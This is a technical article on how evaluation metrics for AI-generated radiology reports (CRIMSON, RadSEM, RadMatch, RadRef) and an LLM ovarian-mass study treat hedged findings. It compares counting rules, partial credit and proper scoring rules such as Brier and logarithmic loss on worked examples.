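
*Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* (Soccio, Di Napoli and colleagues, 2026) applied the intention-to-diagnose rule to a language model. Experts used standard terms to describe 300 masses in or near the ovary from ultrasound scans. The researchers gave the descriptions to ChatGPT, running GPT-5 in autumn 2025, and asked whether each mass was more likely benign or malignant. Surgeons later removed every mass, and pathologists found that 155 were malignant.

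With only the shape, size and blood flow of each mass, ChatGPT gave no clear answer for 27. When the prompt also included CA125, a blood marker for ovarian cancer, the number fell to 13. Soccio and colleagues compared these answers with an expert's judgment, a statistical model called ADNEX, and a checklist called the Simple Rules, which didn't apply to 74 of the masses. The first column of accuracy figures below is theirs, and the other two follow from their counts:

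| Method | No clear answer | Accuracy, unclear as errors | Accuracy, unclear left out | Accuracy, unclear as malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| ADNEX | 0 | 74.7% | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| ChatGPT with CA125 | 13 | 74.7% | 78.0% | 76.7% |
| ChatGPT without CA125 | 27 | 73.3% | 80.6% | 78.0% |
| Simple Rules | 74 | 66.7% | 88.5% | 83.7% |

The Simple Rules rank first, second or last depending on how unclear cases are handled. Of the 74 masses they couldn't classify, 51 (69%) were malignant, so a "not applicable" result itself suggested malignancy, with a likelihood ratio of about 2. ChatGPT's 27 undecided answers covered 14 malignant masses and 13 benign ones, a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1. The intention-to-diagnose rule treats both sets of unclear results alike, even though those from the Simple Rules were intermediate and ChatGPT's were indeterminate.

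The two ChatGPT rows also show how the rule can reward guessing. With CA125, ChatGPT gave 14 more definite answers, with 4 more right and 10 more wrong. Its accuracy still rose from 73.3% to 74.7%, because undecided answers already counted as wrong. With undecided answers left out, accuracy fell from 80.6% to 78.0%. These differences are small, and the researchers asked about each mass only once per prompt, so another run might well give different numbers.

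### What the four generators score

Here is how the generators do against image truth when a scorer leaves out hedged findings or counts them as errors:

| Generator | Radiographs left without hedges | F1, hedges left out | F1, hedges as errors | Accuracy, hedges left out | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hedges where the odds are even) | 80 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 95% | 76% |
| B (hedges instead of asserting) | 60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 97% | 58% |
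| C (asserts instead of hedging) | 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 86% | 86% |
| D (hedges instead of denying) | 20 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 90% | 18% |

D has the highest F1 when hedged findings are left out. It gives a definite answer only for the 20 radiographs where consolidation is nearly always present, and it asserts consolidation in all of them. The 12 cases of consolidation that it hedged on are not counted, so it has no false negatives. A generator could get a perfect score by asserting consolidation in the most obvious radiograph and writing "possible consolidation" for the other 99.

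Accuracy doesn't solve this, because B then comes first without asserting consolidation in anyone. It gives definite answers only for 60 radiographs, nearly all free of consolidation. Publishing the test yield beside the score would show that D answers only 20% of the cases and B only 60%. But Shinkins and colleagues point out that readers may ignore such extra statistics and look only at the familiar accuracy figures.

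Counting hedges as errors ranks C first and A well behind, even though A's hedges are the most reasonable. Under this rule, a hedge can never score higher than a definite answer. If consolidation is present, asserting it gives a true positive and hedging gives a false negative. If it is absent, hedging gives a false positive, as asserting it would.

A's developer could therefore raise its F1 from 0.60 to 0.80 by changing every hedge to an assertion, or to 0.72 by changing them all to denials. Choosing between the two by coin toss for each hedge would raise it to about 0.77.

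The rule makes more sense for a test whose purpose is to settle a question. If a heart scan is unreadable, the patient will probably need the invasive examination that the scan was supposed to replace, so the scan has failed. A radiology report that leaves a question open can still be useful if it identifies the question.

### Rare hedges and unreliable labels

The nine-cell table allows a scorer to reward a generated report for hedging on a finding where the reference report also hedges, which is not possible if hedges are left out or counted as errors. However, it is difficult to get good enough labels to fill the full table.

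Hedges on a single finding can be rare. Consolidation is uncertain in 1.3% of the Boston reports, so a test set of 1,000 would contain about 13 such cases. If the candidate also hedged 13 times, each additional match would raise the F1 for "uncertain" by 0.08. Pooling all the findings gives more uncertain cases, but findings that radiologists often hedge on, such as pneumonia and atelectasis, then dominate the score.

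Labelers also find hedges harder to recognise than plain statements. *High-Fidelity Pseudo-label Generation by Large Language Models* compares CheXbert with a newer labeler, DeBERTa-RAD, on 500 Boston reports:

| Label | CheXbert F1 | DeBERTa-RAD F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.930 | 0.935 |
| Absent | 0.965 | 0.968 |
| Uncertain | 0.798 | 0.852 |

Those scores may overstate performance on difficult wording. In a sample of 100 challenging cases from the same paper, radiologists judged CheXbert correct on 60.5% of uncertain findings and DeBERTa-RAD correct on 75.1%. Labelers can also perform much worse at a new hospital, as the CheXpert labeler did on hedged mentions of consolidation in the Boston reports.

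These errors limit the score that even a perfect candidate can get. Suppose a candidate hedges on exactly the same findings as the reference but in different words, and the labeler detects 80% of the hedges in each text, independently. It then detects both hedges in 64% of the pairs, so the F1 for "uncertain" is 2 × 0.64 / (0.80 + 0.80) = 0.80, even if the labeler never mistakes anything else for a hedge. In general, the ceiling equals the detection rate. The older labeler found 3 of 17 hedges on consolidation in the Boston reports, so the ceiling there would be about 0.18.

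A candidate that copies the radiologist's exact phrase may avoid this penalty, because the labeler will probably make the same mistake on both texts. The copied phrase then scores higher than an equally good paraphrase.

Predicting from the image where a radiologist will hedge is harder still. Raghaw, Dar and colleagues (2026), in *CliQ-RRG*, trained an image classifier to predict which of CheXbert's four labels the radiologist's report would receive for each of 13 findings:

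| Label | Share of labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 41.2% | 0.623 |
| Positive | 28.4% | 0.549 |
| Not mentioned | 17.8% | 0.454 |
| Uncertain | 12.6% | 0.395 |

"Uncertain" has the lowest score, but it is also the rarest label, and rarity alone lowers F1. If a classifier guessed at random, using each label as often as it occurs, its expected precision and recall for each label would equal that label's share of the data. Its F1 would be about 0.13 for "uncertain" and 0.28 for "positive". Compared with random guessing, the trained classifier learned something about when radiologists hedge. The mix of labels here is very different from that in the full Boston data, where about nine reports in ten don't mention consolidation, so these scores may not hold for ordinary reports.

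The system doesn't make full use of the third class. The classifier's labels help guide the report, but the final report consists of a short summary and a list of questions with yes-or-no answers, so a question such as "Is there consolidation?" can't be answered "possibly".

### Whose doubt should a generator copy?

Even with perfect labels, radiologists would still hedge differently. Suppose the reference reports come from a radiologist who, like Generator B, writes "possible consolidation" even in cases where consolidation is nearly always present. B now scores 1.00 for the "uncertain" class and A scores 0.67. A is penalized for asserting consolidation in 20 radiographs, although it is correct in 18 of them.

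Training a generator on this score would teach it the radiologist's caution as well as their judgment. If several radiologists reported on each image, a scorer could check whether they shared the doubt, but most reference sets have one report per image. A scorer that first matches the finding and then grades certainty as an attribute would face the same difficulty, because it still needs a reference report to determine how certain the candidate should have been.

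## Fixed partial credit for a hedged finding

Fixed partial credit gives "possible consolidation" a share of the credit for "consolidation", such as half, instead of counting it as positive or negative. The scorer sets that share in advance, regardless of how likely the phrase makes the finding sound. Unlike either yes-or-no rule, half credit penalizes both kinds of over-hedging in the invented test set, but it still creates no incentive to hedge uncertain findings.

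Three metrics from 2026 use some version of partial credit. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) and *RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) multiply the credit for a finding by a fraction when the candidate report gets its certainty wrong. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) sorts such findings into "partly correct" and "incorrect". All three use language models instead of a labeler with a fixed list of findings.

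### Matching the finding, then grading its certainty

In each metric, a language model splits both reports into single findings and pairs those that describe the same abnormality. It pairs "possible consolidation" in the candidate report with "consolidation" in the reference, so the candidate gets some credit for identifying the abnormality. The metric then grades the pair on attributes such as certainty, location and size.

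This order lets a metric handle some problems that a single "uncertain" label can't. RadMatch instructs its language model to separate doubt about a finding from doubt about its cause. The model treats "haze, possibly pulmonary edema" as a possible edema, but a finding that is "likely due to" something else stays definite. If a report asserts a finding in one section and hedges it in the final impression, RadMatch keeps the impression's wording because the doctor acts on the impression. The CheXpert labeler would mark the same finding positive.

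All three metrics can also penalize over-commitment. If the radiologist writes "possible consolidation" and the candidate writes "consolidation", the two reports match on the finding but differ in certainty.

### How much credit a hedge keeps

CRIMSON gives each finding a weight, w, according to how urgent it is. If the candidate matches the finding, it earns:

credit = w × w / (w + E)

E is the sum of the attribute errors. Each error adds 0.5 if it is significant, meaning that it could change the patient's treatment, and nothing if it is negligible. A language model decides which. With one significant certainty error, the credits are:

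| Type of finding | Weight | Credit without errors | Credit with the certainty error | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | two thirds |
| Actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | half |
| Neither actionable nor urgent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 | one third |

Findings that are benign or expected at the patient's age have a weight of zero. Baharoon and colleagues list consolidation as actionable but not urgent, so "possible consolidation" earns half credit if the radiologist asserted consolidation and the difference is significant. If the candidate report also put it in the wrong lung, E would be 1 and the credit would drop to a third.

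RadSEM treats words that signal uncertainty as details of an abnormal finding, like its size or shape. It multiplies the credit by 1 if the details in the two sentences are equivalent, by 0.75 if they overlap, and by 0.5 if they have none in common. "Possible consolidation" and "consolidation" share no details, so the multiplier would presumably be 0.5. If both sentences also described the consolidation as patchy, it would be 0.75. So the same hedge lowers the credit less when other details match.

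The effect on the final score is often much smaller than those multipliers suggest. RadSEM computes an F1 for the abnormal findings, which makes up 90% of the score when the reports also contain normal findings:

F1 = 2M / (2M + U)

Here M is the matched credit and U is the number of findings in either report that have no match. Suppose the reference asserts four abnormal findings and the candidate reports three of them. F1 is 0.86 if the candidate asserts all three, and 0.75 if it hedges all three and each receives half credit.

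When every abnormal finding has a match, RadSEM uses a milder formula:

F1 = 1 − (0.25 / √n) × (1 − q)

Here n is the number of matched pairs and q is their average multiplier. If the reference has one abnormal finding and the candidate hedges it, half credit gives an F1 of 0.88. With four abnormal findings, all hedged, F1 is 0.94. A generator that softened every assertion, as Generator B does, would lose very little, and would lose less the more findings it softened. Yang and colleagues deliberately made this adjustment mild so that a difference in detail wouldn't count as much as an omission. They accept that it may penalize too little where details are clinically decisive. Whether a finding is definite or only possible will often be such a detail.

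RadMatch ranks findings on six levels of certainty. The highest is a definite finding, including phrases like "consistent with". Below it come "probably" and "suspicious for", then "possibly", "may represent" and "cannot be excluded", then "less likely", then "unlikely" and "no definite", and finally absence. A match is partly correct if the findings differ by one level, which counts as a minor difference, and incorrect if they differ by two or more, which counts as major. "Possible rib fracture" is therefore an incorrect match for "rib fracture".

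The ladder separates phrases that the CheXpert labeler groups together, though it still puts "cannot be excluded" at the same level as "possibly". The bigger problem is that RadMatch records partial credit in its detailed output but leaves it out of its main score. That score is a count of errors, in which a partly correct match adds nothing and an incorrect one adds as much as leaving the finding out. When the radiologist asserts a finding, "probable" therefore gets full credit and "possible" gets none.

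### Should a hedge cost more when the stakes are higher?

CRIMSON gives a hedged urgent finding two thirds of its full credit and a hedged minor finding one third. This seems backwards, because hedging on a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air compresses the heart and lungs, could delay treatment that the patient needs within minutes.

The pattern comes from the formula, which sets the same error of 0.5 against a larger weight. Baharoon and colleagues argue that a report deserves partial credit when it gets a secondary attribute wrong, because it can still direct a radiologist's attention to the right abnormality. This help is worth more when the finding is urgent, so one could defend the pattern, but they don't present it as a deliberate choice.

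It is also less strange when the loss is measured in points rather than as a share of each finding's weight. The urgent finding loses 0.33 points, the actionable one 0.25 and the minor one 0.17. CRIMSON divides the total credit by the total weight of the findings in the reference. If a reference asserts one urgent finding and one minor one, hedging the urgent one lowers the score from 1 to 0.73 and hedging the minor one lowers it to 0.87, so hedging the more serious finding lowers the score more, as it should. The order reverses only between reports with a single finding each, where the hedged urgent finding scores 0.67 and the hedged minor one scores 0.33. This reversal may be rare, because a language model would probably classify a certainty error on a minor finding as negligible.

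RadMatch applies the same ladder to emergencies and less urgent findings, except that any difference in certainty is minor when both reports describe a routine finding, one that needs no follow-up or treatment. If the radiologist asserts a pneumothorax, RadMatch therefore doesn't penalize "probable pneumothorax" but penalizes "possible pneumothorax" as much as not mentioning one. That penalty is hard to defend, because a doctor who reads "possible pneumothorax" will probably check for it.

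RadMatch is most lenient about hedges on routine findings, while CRIMSON's formula deducts the largest share of credit when the hedged finding is minor. Neither paper tests its rule by asking radiologists to compare hedged reports of urgent and minor findings.

### A hedged finding that the reference lacks

Partial credit for right hedges is only half of a rule, because some hedged findings won't be in the reference at all. Here the three metrics agree, and none of them gives a discount:

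| Reference report | CRIMSON | RadSEM | RadMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts consolidation | Half credit if the difference is significant, full credit if not | Half or three quarters of a match | One error |
| Doesn't mention consolidation | Full penalty for a false finding | One unmatched finding | One error |

(The candidate says "possible consolidation" in both rows.)

CRIMSON subtracts the full weight of a false finding, and the paper describes no reduction for hedging. This penalty has a large effect when the reference report is normal. A normal candidate report scores 1, while one that reports either "consolidation" or "possible consolidation" scores −0.33.

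Corbière and colleagues padded 200 candidate chest X-ray reports with three hedged abnormal statements each. RadMatch's error count rose by an average of 2.33 per report, or about 0.78 per hedge. Adding five generic normal statements raised it by only 0.08. They consider the increase from the hedged statements correct because the reference doesn't support them.

Giving no credit for a hedged finding that the reference report doesn't support rightly prevents a generator from improving its score by writing "possible" about everything, as it sometimes can when uncertain findings count as positive. But a mistaken "possible consolidation" is still penalized as much as a mistaken "consolidation", although the second is more likely to lead to needless treatment. An unsupported hedge may also be right, since radiologists leave out some findings that are visible on the image.

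The penalty for these hedges can affect whether a system scores better than a fixed normal report that is identical for every patient. Corbière and colleagues scored MedGemma 27B, an open medical model from Google, on 2,347 studies from the Boston data, and describe its reports as containing hedged, unsupported findings. Its reports averaged 3.31 significant errors, while the fixed report averaged 2.53. MedGemma missed or contradicted fewer findings (2.09 against 2.48) but made many more unsupported claims (1.22 against 0.05). The two would tie if an unsupported claim counted a third as much as a missed or contradicted finding. Perhaps only some of the unsupported claims were hedges, so a discount for hedging alone might not close the gap.

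The blurred bedside film is also a problem for RadMatch. RadMatch treats "pneumothorax cannot be excluded" as an abnormal finding, so this cautious sentence counts as an error if the reference says there is no pneumothorax. However, its instructions leave out remarks about the quality of the examination, such as a statement that the exam doesn't show a structure adequately. A generator could therefore write that the top of the lung is hard to see, without being penalized, and leave the doctor to work out that a small pneumothorax might be hidden there.

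### Do the metrics detect certainty errors?

Corbière and colleagues also created a test set, MetricEval-BodyCT, that records certainty errors separately. A language model wrote three altered versions of each of 100 real chest or abdominal CT reports, and most of the 300 versions contained deliberate errors. Four radiologists, two to each version, compared the versions with the originals without knowing which errors the team had planted.

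The radiologists logged 1,582 errors. Certainty errors were the second most common type at 14% (about 220), behind invented findings (57%) and ahead of omissions (9%). The radiologists judged 29% of all errors clinically significant, but the share may differ for certainty errors. The frequencies are also a poor guide to how often real report generators make each type of error, because the team chose which errors to plant and two readers could each log the same one.

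The radiologists agreed fairly well on how many certainty errors each version contained. Their Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the reports, was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It was 0.82 for invented findings, so certainty is harder to judge but not purely subjective.

The metrics did far worse. GREEN, an earlier metric that also uses a language model, had the best result against the radiologists' certainty counts, at 0.09. RadMatch reached 0.06 and CRIMSON 0.01, and none of the three was clearly different from zero.

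This comparison is a poor test of whether the metrics can recognise a certainty error, because it used only each metric's overall score for a report. Suppose one version of a report contains a single certainty error and another contains four invented findings but no certainty errors. A good overall score should rank the first version higher, but ranking by certainty errors alone puts the second higher. A metric that ranked the two versions correctly overall would therefore do badly on this comparison.

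By a rough calculation, even a perfect count of all errors would have a Pearson correlation of only about 0.37 (the square root of 0.14) with the count of certainty errors. This assumes that the different kinds of error occur independently and that the variance of each count is proportional to how common that error is. Kendall's tau is usually lower than the Pearson correlation for the same data. Also, only 40 of the 100 studies had versions that differed in their certainty counts, so there was little to measure.

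The metrics did not reach even that low ceiling, so they may well be missing certainty errors too. RadMatch records a certainty grade for each matched pair that it sends for grading, so a fairer test would compare its count of certainty errors with the radiologists' count.

The other validation results are also inconclusive. In a separate review of 60 studies, radiologists changed 12 of the 44 minor or major grades that RadMatch had given, but those figures pool all attributes. Yang and colleagues tested RadSEM on 2,448 reports by turning more and more abnormal findings into normal ones and finally reversing every statement. RadSEM ranked the versions very consistently, but no version changed only the certainty of a finding, so the test can't show whether 0.5 and 0.75 are sensible multipliers. Baharoon and colleagues' set of 30 difficult cases has categories for location and measurement errors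 but none for certainty.

### What the four generators score

The simplest form of half credit counts each hedge as half an assertion. If the radiograph shows consolidation, the hedge adds half a true positive and half a false negative. If it doesn't, the hedge adds half a false positive. The last column below instead charges a mistaken hedge in full, as the three metrics do:

| Generator | True positives | False positives | False negatives | F1 | F1, mistaken hedges cost in full |
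|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hedges where the odds are even) | 23 | 7 | 7 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| B (hedges instead of asserting) | 14 | 6 | 16 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| C (asserts instead of hedging) | 28 | 12 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| D (hedges instead of denying) | 24 | 36 | 6 | 0.53 | 0.39 |

Half credit puts both over-hedgers, B and D, well below A, and B no longer scores zero. If over-hedging were the only concern, half credit would be a clear improvement on both yes-or-no rules.

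C still ranks first, though. By deleting "possible" from every report, A's developer could raise A's score to 0.80 from 0.77, or from 0.71 if mistaken hedges receive the full penalty.

The published metrics can be harsher than plain half credit. Suppose the reference reports state plainly whether each radiograph shows consolidation and contain no other findings, and suppose CRIMSON treats every hedge on a real finding as a significant certainty error. The results would be:

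| Generator | Average CRIMSON score | RadMatch errors in 100 reports | RadMatch errors with "probable" instead of "possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.77 | 24 | 14 |
| B | 0.68 | 42 | 14 |
| C | 0.82 | 14 | 14 |
| D | 0.01 | 82 | 70 |
| A program that always denies consolidation | 0.70 | 30 | 30 |

On both metrics, B does worse than a program that ignores the image and always writes "no consolidation". That seems wrong for a generator whose only fault is that it hedges too much. RadMatch in effect counts every hedge as an error, because "possible" is scored as wrong whether or not consolidation is present.

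Replacing "possible" with "probable" removes 10 of A's 24 errors and 28 of B's 42, so RadMatch rewards the change in both cases. The new word would be more accurate for B, because 70% of its hedged radiographs show consolidation, but less accurate for A, where only half do.

### Why a plain answer is always at least as good

C's lead doesn't depend on the numbers in this test set. Let s be the confidence that a report states, with 0 for a denial, 0.5 for a hedge and 1 for an assertion. Suppose the score rises in a straight line with s when the finding is present and falls in a straight line when it is absent:

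score if present = a + b × s

score if absent = c − d × s

A generator that believes the finding has probability p can expect:

expected score = p × a + (1 − p) × c + s × [p × b − (1 − p) × d]

The generator's choice of s affects only the last term, and the bracket doesn't contain s. If the bracket is positive, raising s helps, so the best answer is an assertion. If it is negative, the best answer is a denial. If it is zero, all answers tie. A hedge is therefore never better than the best plain answer.

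Suppose a correct assertion or denial scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and a hedge scores 0.5. A generator that estimates a 70% chance of consolidation can expect 0.7 from asserting it, 0.5 from hedging and 0.3 from denying it. At 55%, the expected scores are 0.55, 0.5 and 0.45, so asserting is still best even though the evidence is nearly even. Changing the penalty for false findings moves the probability at which denial becomes better than assertion, but hedging never beats both as long as it scores halfway between them. Hedging can be the best choice only under a nonlinear score, such as some of those based on probabilities.

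F1 is a ratio, so the argument needs one more step. Take a group of h hedges, of which k are real, and give each a fraction x of the weight of an assertion. With TP, A and R counted before the hedges, as in the earlier formulas:

F1 = (2TP + 2kx) / (A + R + hx)

As x goes from 0 to 1, this fraction rises throughout if 2k/h is greater than 2TP / (A + R), falls throughout if it is smaller, and stays the same if the two are equal. So for any group of hedges, either asserting them all or denying them all gives an F1 at least as high as half credit does. For A's hedges, the F1 is 0.72 at x = 0, 0.77 at x = 0.5 and 0.80 at x = 1.

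When the reference contains no hedges, CRIMSON, RadSEM and RadMatch give hedges even less credit than a straight line would. A hedge on a real finding scores no higher than an assertion, and a hedge on an absent finding is penalized as much as an assertion. Asserting a finding therefore scores at least as well as hedging it, and usually better, however likely the finding is to be present.

A hedged finding can have the highest expected score only if the radiologist may have hedged too. Under CRIMSON, if every difference in certainty is significant, "possible consolidation" has a higher expected score than "consolidation" when the radiologist is more likely to have written the hedged version than the plain one. A generator trained on that score would therefore learn the radiologist's hedging habits, as it would with a separate uncertainty class.

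## Credit weighted by the probability a hedge conveys

Half credit fails because it changes linearly with the confidence stated in a report, so one of the two definite answers always scores at least as well as a hedge. Curved scores, which weather forecasters have used for decades, avoid this problem. A scorer can apply them to reports by assigning each phrase a probability. A generator then scores best, on average, by using the phrase whose probability is closest to its own estimate. This is the only convention that ranks Generator A first when its reports are scored against what the images show, but that ranking depends on the probability assigned to "possible".

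### From a phrase to a penalty

The scorer first turns the candidate's wording into a probability, q. An assertion becomes 1, a denial becomes 0, and a hedge becomes something in between, taken from a survey or a ranking of phrases. The scorer then needs the truth, y, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. (If the truth is itself uncertain, it can be a probability too.) Finally, a scoring rule turns q and y into a penalty, where lower is better. The two best-known rules are:

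Brier loss = (q − y)²

logarithmic loss = −log(q) if the finding is present, −log(1 − q) if it is absent

In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) trace the Brier score to a 1950 paper by Brier and the logarithmic score to a 1952 paper by Good. Brier wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play".

Here are the penalties for five ways of mentioning consolidation, with natural logarithms. The values for "most likely" and "less likely" are the two radiologists' estimates from *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, and "possible" is set at even odds:

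| Candidate report | q | Brier, if present | Brier, if absent | Logarithmic, if present | Logarithmic, if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Consolidation" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |
| "Most likely consolidation" | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 1.83 |
| "Possible consolidation" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| "Less likely consolidation" | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 1.77 | 0.19 |
| "No consolidation" | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 |

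The Brier rule makes hedging worthwhile because its penalty for "possible" is a quarter of the penalty for an unhedged error, rather than the half it would be under half credit.

### Why an honest hedge scores best

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can't expect to do better than by stating the probability it believes, and strictly proper if every other statement is worse. The proof for the Brier rule is short. Suppose the generator believes that consolidation has probability p and writes a phrase that the scorer reads as q. Its expected loss is:

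p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on what the generator writes. The square is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so no other answer scores as well as stating the true belief.

If a generator assigns consolidation a 70% probability, asserting it has an expected loss of 0.30, denying it 0.70, and writing "possible" 0.25, so the hedge is best. At 90%, the expected loss from asserting falls to 0.10, while the hedge's stays at 0.25. Among these three options, the best is the one whose conveyed probability q is closest to the generator's probability p. The generator should therefore deny the finding below 25%, hedge between 25% and 75%, and assert it above 75%.

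It isn't enough for a scoring rule to be proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the example of zero-one loss, the ordinary error rate when a forecast counts as a yes above some threshold and a no below it. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by misstating their probabilities, but they can often exaggerate without hurting it, because the score depends only on which side of the threshold a forecast falls on. With the threshold at 50%, forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score. Scoring a report generator this way therefore doesn't reward it for distinguishing "possible" from "definite".

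### What the four generators score

With assertions read as 1, hedges as 0.5 and denials as 0, A's 20 hedges cost 0.25 each, and its two false assertions and two false denials cost 1 each. That makes 9 points over 100 radiographs, or 0.09. The same sum for the others gives:

| Generator | Brier loss | Part due to misread odds | Part due to mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (hedges where the odds are even) | 0.090 | 0.003 | 0.087 |
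| B (hedges instead of asserting) | 0.120 | 0.017 | 0.103 |
| C (asserts instead of hedging) | 0.140 | 0.037 | 0.103 |
| D (hedges instead of denying) | 0.220 | 0.100 | 0.120 |

A ranks first, and the scoring penalizes both over-hedging and over-commitment. A program that ignored the images and gave every patient a 30% chance of consolidation would have a loss of 0.21, which is better than D's.

The last two columns use the algebra of the proof, with p replaced by the share of each group that actually has consolidation. For example, B's hedges cover 40 radiographs, 70% of which show consolidation. Reading these hedges as 50% adds (0.5 − 0.7)² to the loss per radiograph, which better wording would remove. The rest of the loss comes from putting unlike patients in one group, and no wording applied to the whole group can remove it. B and C have the same loss of this kind because they merge the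 same two groups and differ only in how they describe the merged group.

So the scores depend heavily on what probability the scorer assigns to "possible". If D's hedges are read as 15%, which is how often they turn out to be right, its loss falls from 0.22 to 0.122, almost level with B's 0.12 under the standard reading. If B's hedges are read as 70%, its loss falls to 0.104.

A's lead is more robust than those figures suggest, provided the scorer gives "possible" the same meaning in everyone's reports. D overtakes A only if "possible" means less than about 7%, B overtakes A only if it means more than 80%, and C never overtakes A. A scorer who is unsure whether "possible" means 40% or 60% can still be confident that A is the best of the four, but not about the order of the other three. At 15%, for instance, D beats both B and C.

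### Why the logarithmic rule needs limits

The logarithmic rule is also strictly proper, but it can't rank these generators as they stand. A, B and C each deny consolidation in two patients who have it, and D asserts it in two who don't. Each of those errors has an infinite loss, so all four generators tie.

The usual repair is to set limits, so that a denial counts as, say, 1% and an assertion as 99%. This is defensible, since a radiologist who writes "no consolidation" doesn't mean that it is logically impossible. But the limits matter a great deal:

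| Generator | Limits 5% and 95% | Limits 1% and 99% | Limits 0.1% and 99.9% | Limits 0.01% and 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| D | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

With the tightest limits, B overtakes A because A's assertions are right 90% of the time but are scored as if they were 99.99% certain. No doctor would notice the difference between 99.9% and 99.99%, but using the higher figure adds 2.3 to the loss for every false assertion. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) reports a standing criticism of the logarithmic score, that it is unbounded and sensitive to small changes in the forecast.

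The limits also change when a generator should hedge. Under the Brier rule, "possible" scores better than a denial once the chance of consolidation exceeds 25%. That threshold falls to 15% with limits of 1% and 99%, and to 10% with limits of 0.1% and 99.9%. A developer who trained on this version would get a generator that hedges more often, even without intending to.

Two proper rules can disagree. The Brier rule puts C well ahead of D, while the logarithmic rule with tight limits does the reverse. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that this can happen with any imperfect forecasters, even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule has to suit the use. For report scoring, the Brier rule seems the safer default because its worst penalty is 1 and it needs no limits.

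### When the radiologist hedged too

Everything so far assumes that somebody knows whether consolidation is present. If the only ground truth is a reference report with the phrase "possible consolidation", the scorer can turn that phrase into a probability too, and use it as a soft target, p. The expected Brier loss is then the expression from the proof, (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term is the same for every candidate scored against that reference, so the scorer can drop it and keep the squared difference between the two reports' probabilities.

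Suppose again that the radiologist writes exactly as A does. A's loss is 0, B's and C's are each 0.05, and D's is 0.15. A flat contradiction has a loss of 1, four times the loss for a step from "possible" to either plain answer.

Soft targets also distinguish hedges that a labeler groups together. If the radiologist writes "less likely" and the candidate writes "most likely", both get the label "uncertain", and scoring uncertainty as a separate class counts them as a match. With the values above, the two phrases differ by 0.67 and the loss is 0.45.

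Researchers already use soft targets to train image classifiers. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Expert Uncertainty Guided Generalized Label Smoothing for Medical Noisy Label Learning*, put the wording of chest X-ray reports on a seven-step scale and gave each step a target value:

| Certainty in the report | Target for "present" |
|---|---|
| Definitely positive | 1.125 |
| Highly confident | 0.917 |
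| Moderately confident | 0.709 |
| Ambiguous | 0.5 |
| Moderately against | 0.292 |
| Strongly against | 0.083 |
| Definitely negative | −0.125 |

The researchers set the end values outside the range from 0 to 1 to push the classifier harder when the radiologist was sure. That may help training, but the values aren't probabilities, and a scorer shouldn't use them. The researchers spaced the steps in between evenly with a formula they tuned. They did not measure how often patients at each step had the disease.

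In their study of radiologists' calibration, Wang and colleagues instead set the target for a hedged reference to the share of the phrase's probability curve that lies above one half. For a phrase centred on 50% the target is still 0.5, but for stronger phrases it moves towards certainty. For example, about 91% of a Beta(7,3) curve, which has a mean of 70%, lies above one half. The target would then be 0.91, and a candidate that matched the radiologist's 70% would look underconfident. For scoring reports, the mean seems the better choice.

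As with a separate uncertainty class, though, a candidate still loses marks for asserting obvious consolidation if the radiologist hedged on it.

### RadRef: scoring against a model's reading of the image

*RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) scores a candidate report without a reference report by comparing it with what other AI models detect in the radiograph. This is useful when no reference exists, for instance when a hospital wants to check a draft before a radiologist has read the image.

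For each of 69 findings, RadRef prompts MedGemma 27B with two questions, whether the finding is present and whether the chest is free of it, and averages the two answers into a belief, I, between 0 and 1. Using both questions guards against a bias toward yes answers. A second model, RadVLM, generates five descriptions of the image without being prompted about any particular finding. If four of the five mention the finding, the belief is at least 0.8.

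Another language model then sorts the candidate's findings into asserted, denied and unmentioned. RadRef applies the Brier rule with I as the soft target and treats an unmentioned finding as a forecast of one half. It then subtracts the loss for that forecast, so that silence scores exactly zero:

credit for an assertion = I − 3/4

credit for a denial = 1/4 − I

credit for silence = 0

An assertion therefore has a higher expected score than silence only when the generator's belief that the finding is present is above 75%, and a denial only when that belief is below 25%. These are the same thresholds as for the three-word generator above, except that between them the generator stays silent instead of hedging.

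RadRef has no separate category for hedged findings. It instructs its parser to list "possible effusion" as present, which builds the uncertain-as-positive convention into a proper scoring rule. If a generator and the image models both give a finding a 70% probability, writing "possible" lowers the generator's score by 0.05, so it would score higher by omitting the finding.

The repair is simple. Suppose the parser kept hedges separate and the scorer read them as q = 0.75. By the same arithmetic, a hedge would earn 0.5 × I − 0.3125:

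| Belief from the image | Assertion | Hedge read as 0.75 | Silence | Denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.06 | **0** | −0.25 |
| 0.70 | −0.05 | **0.04** | 0 | −0.45 |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | **0.09** | 0 | −0.55 |
| 0.95 | **0.20** | 0.16 | 0 | −0.70 |

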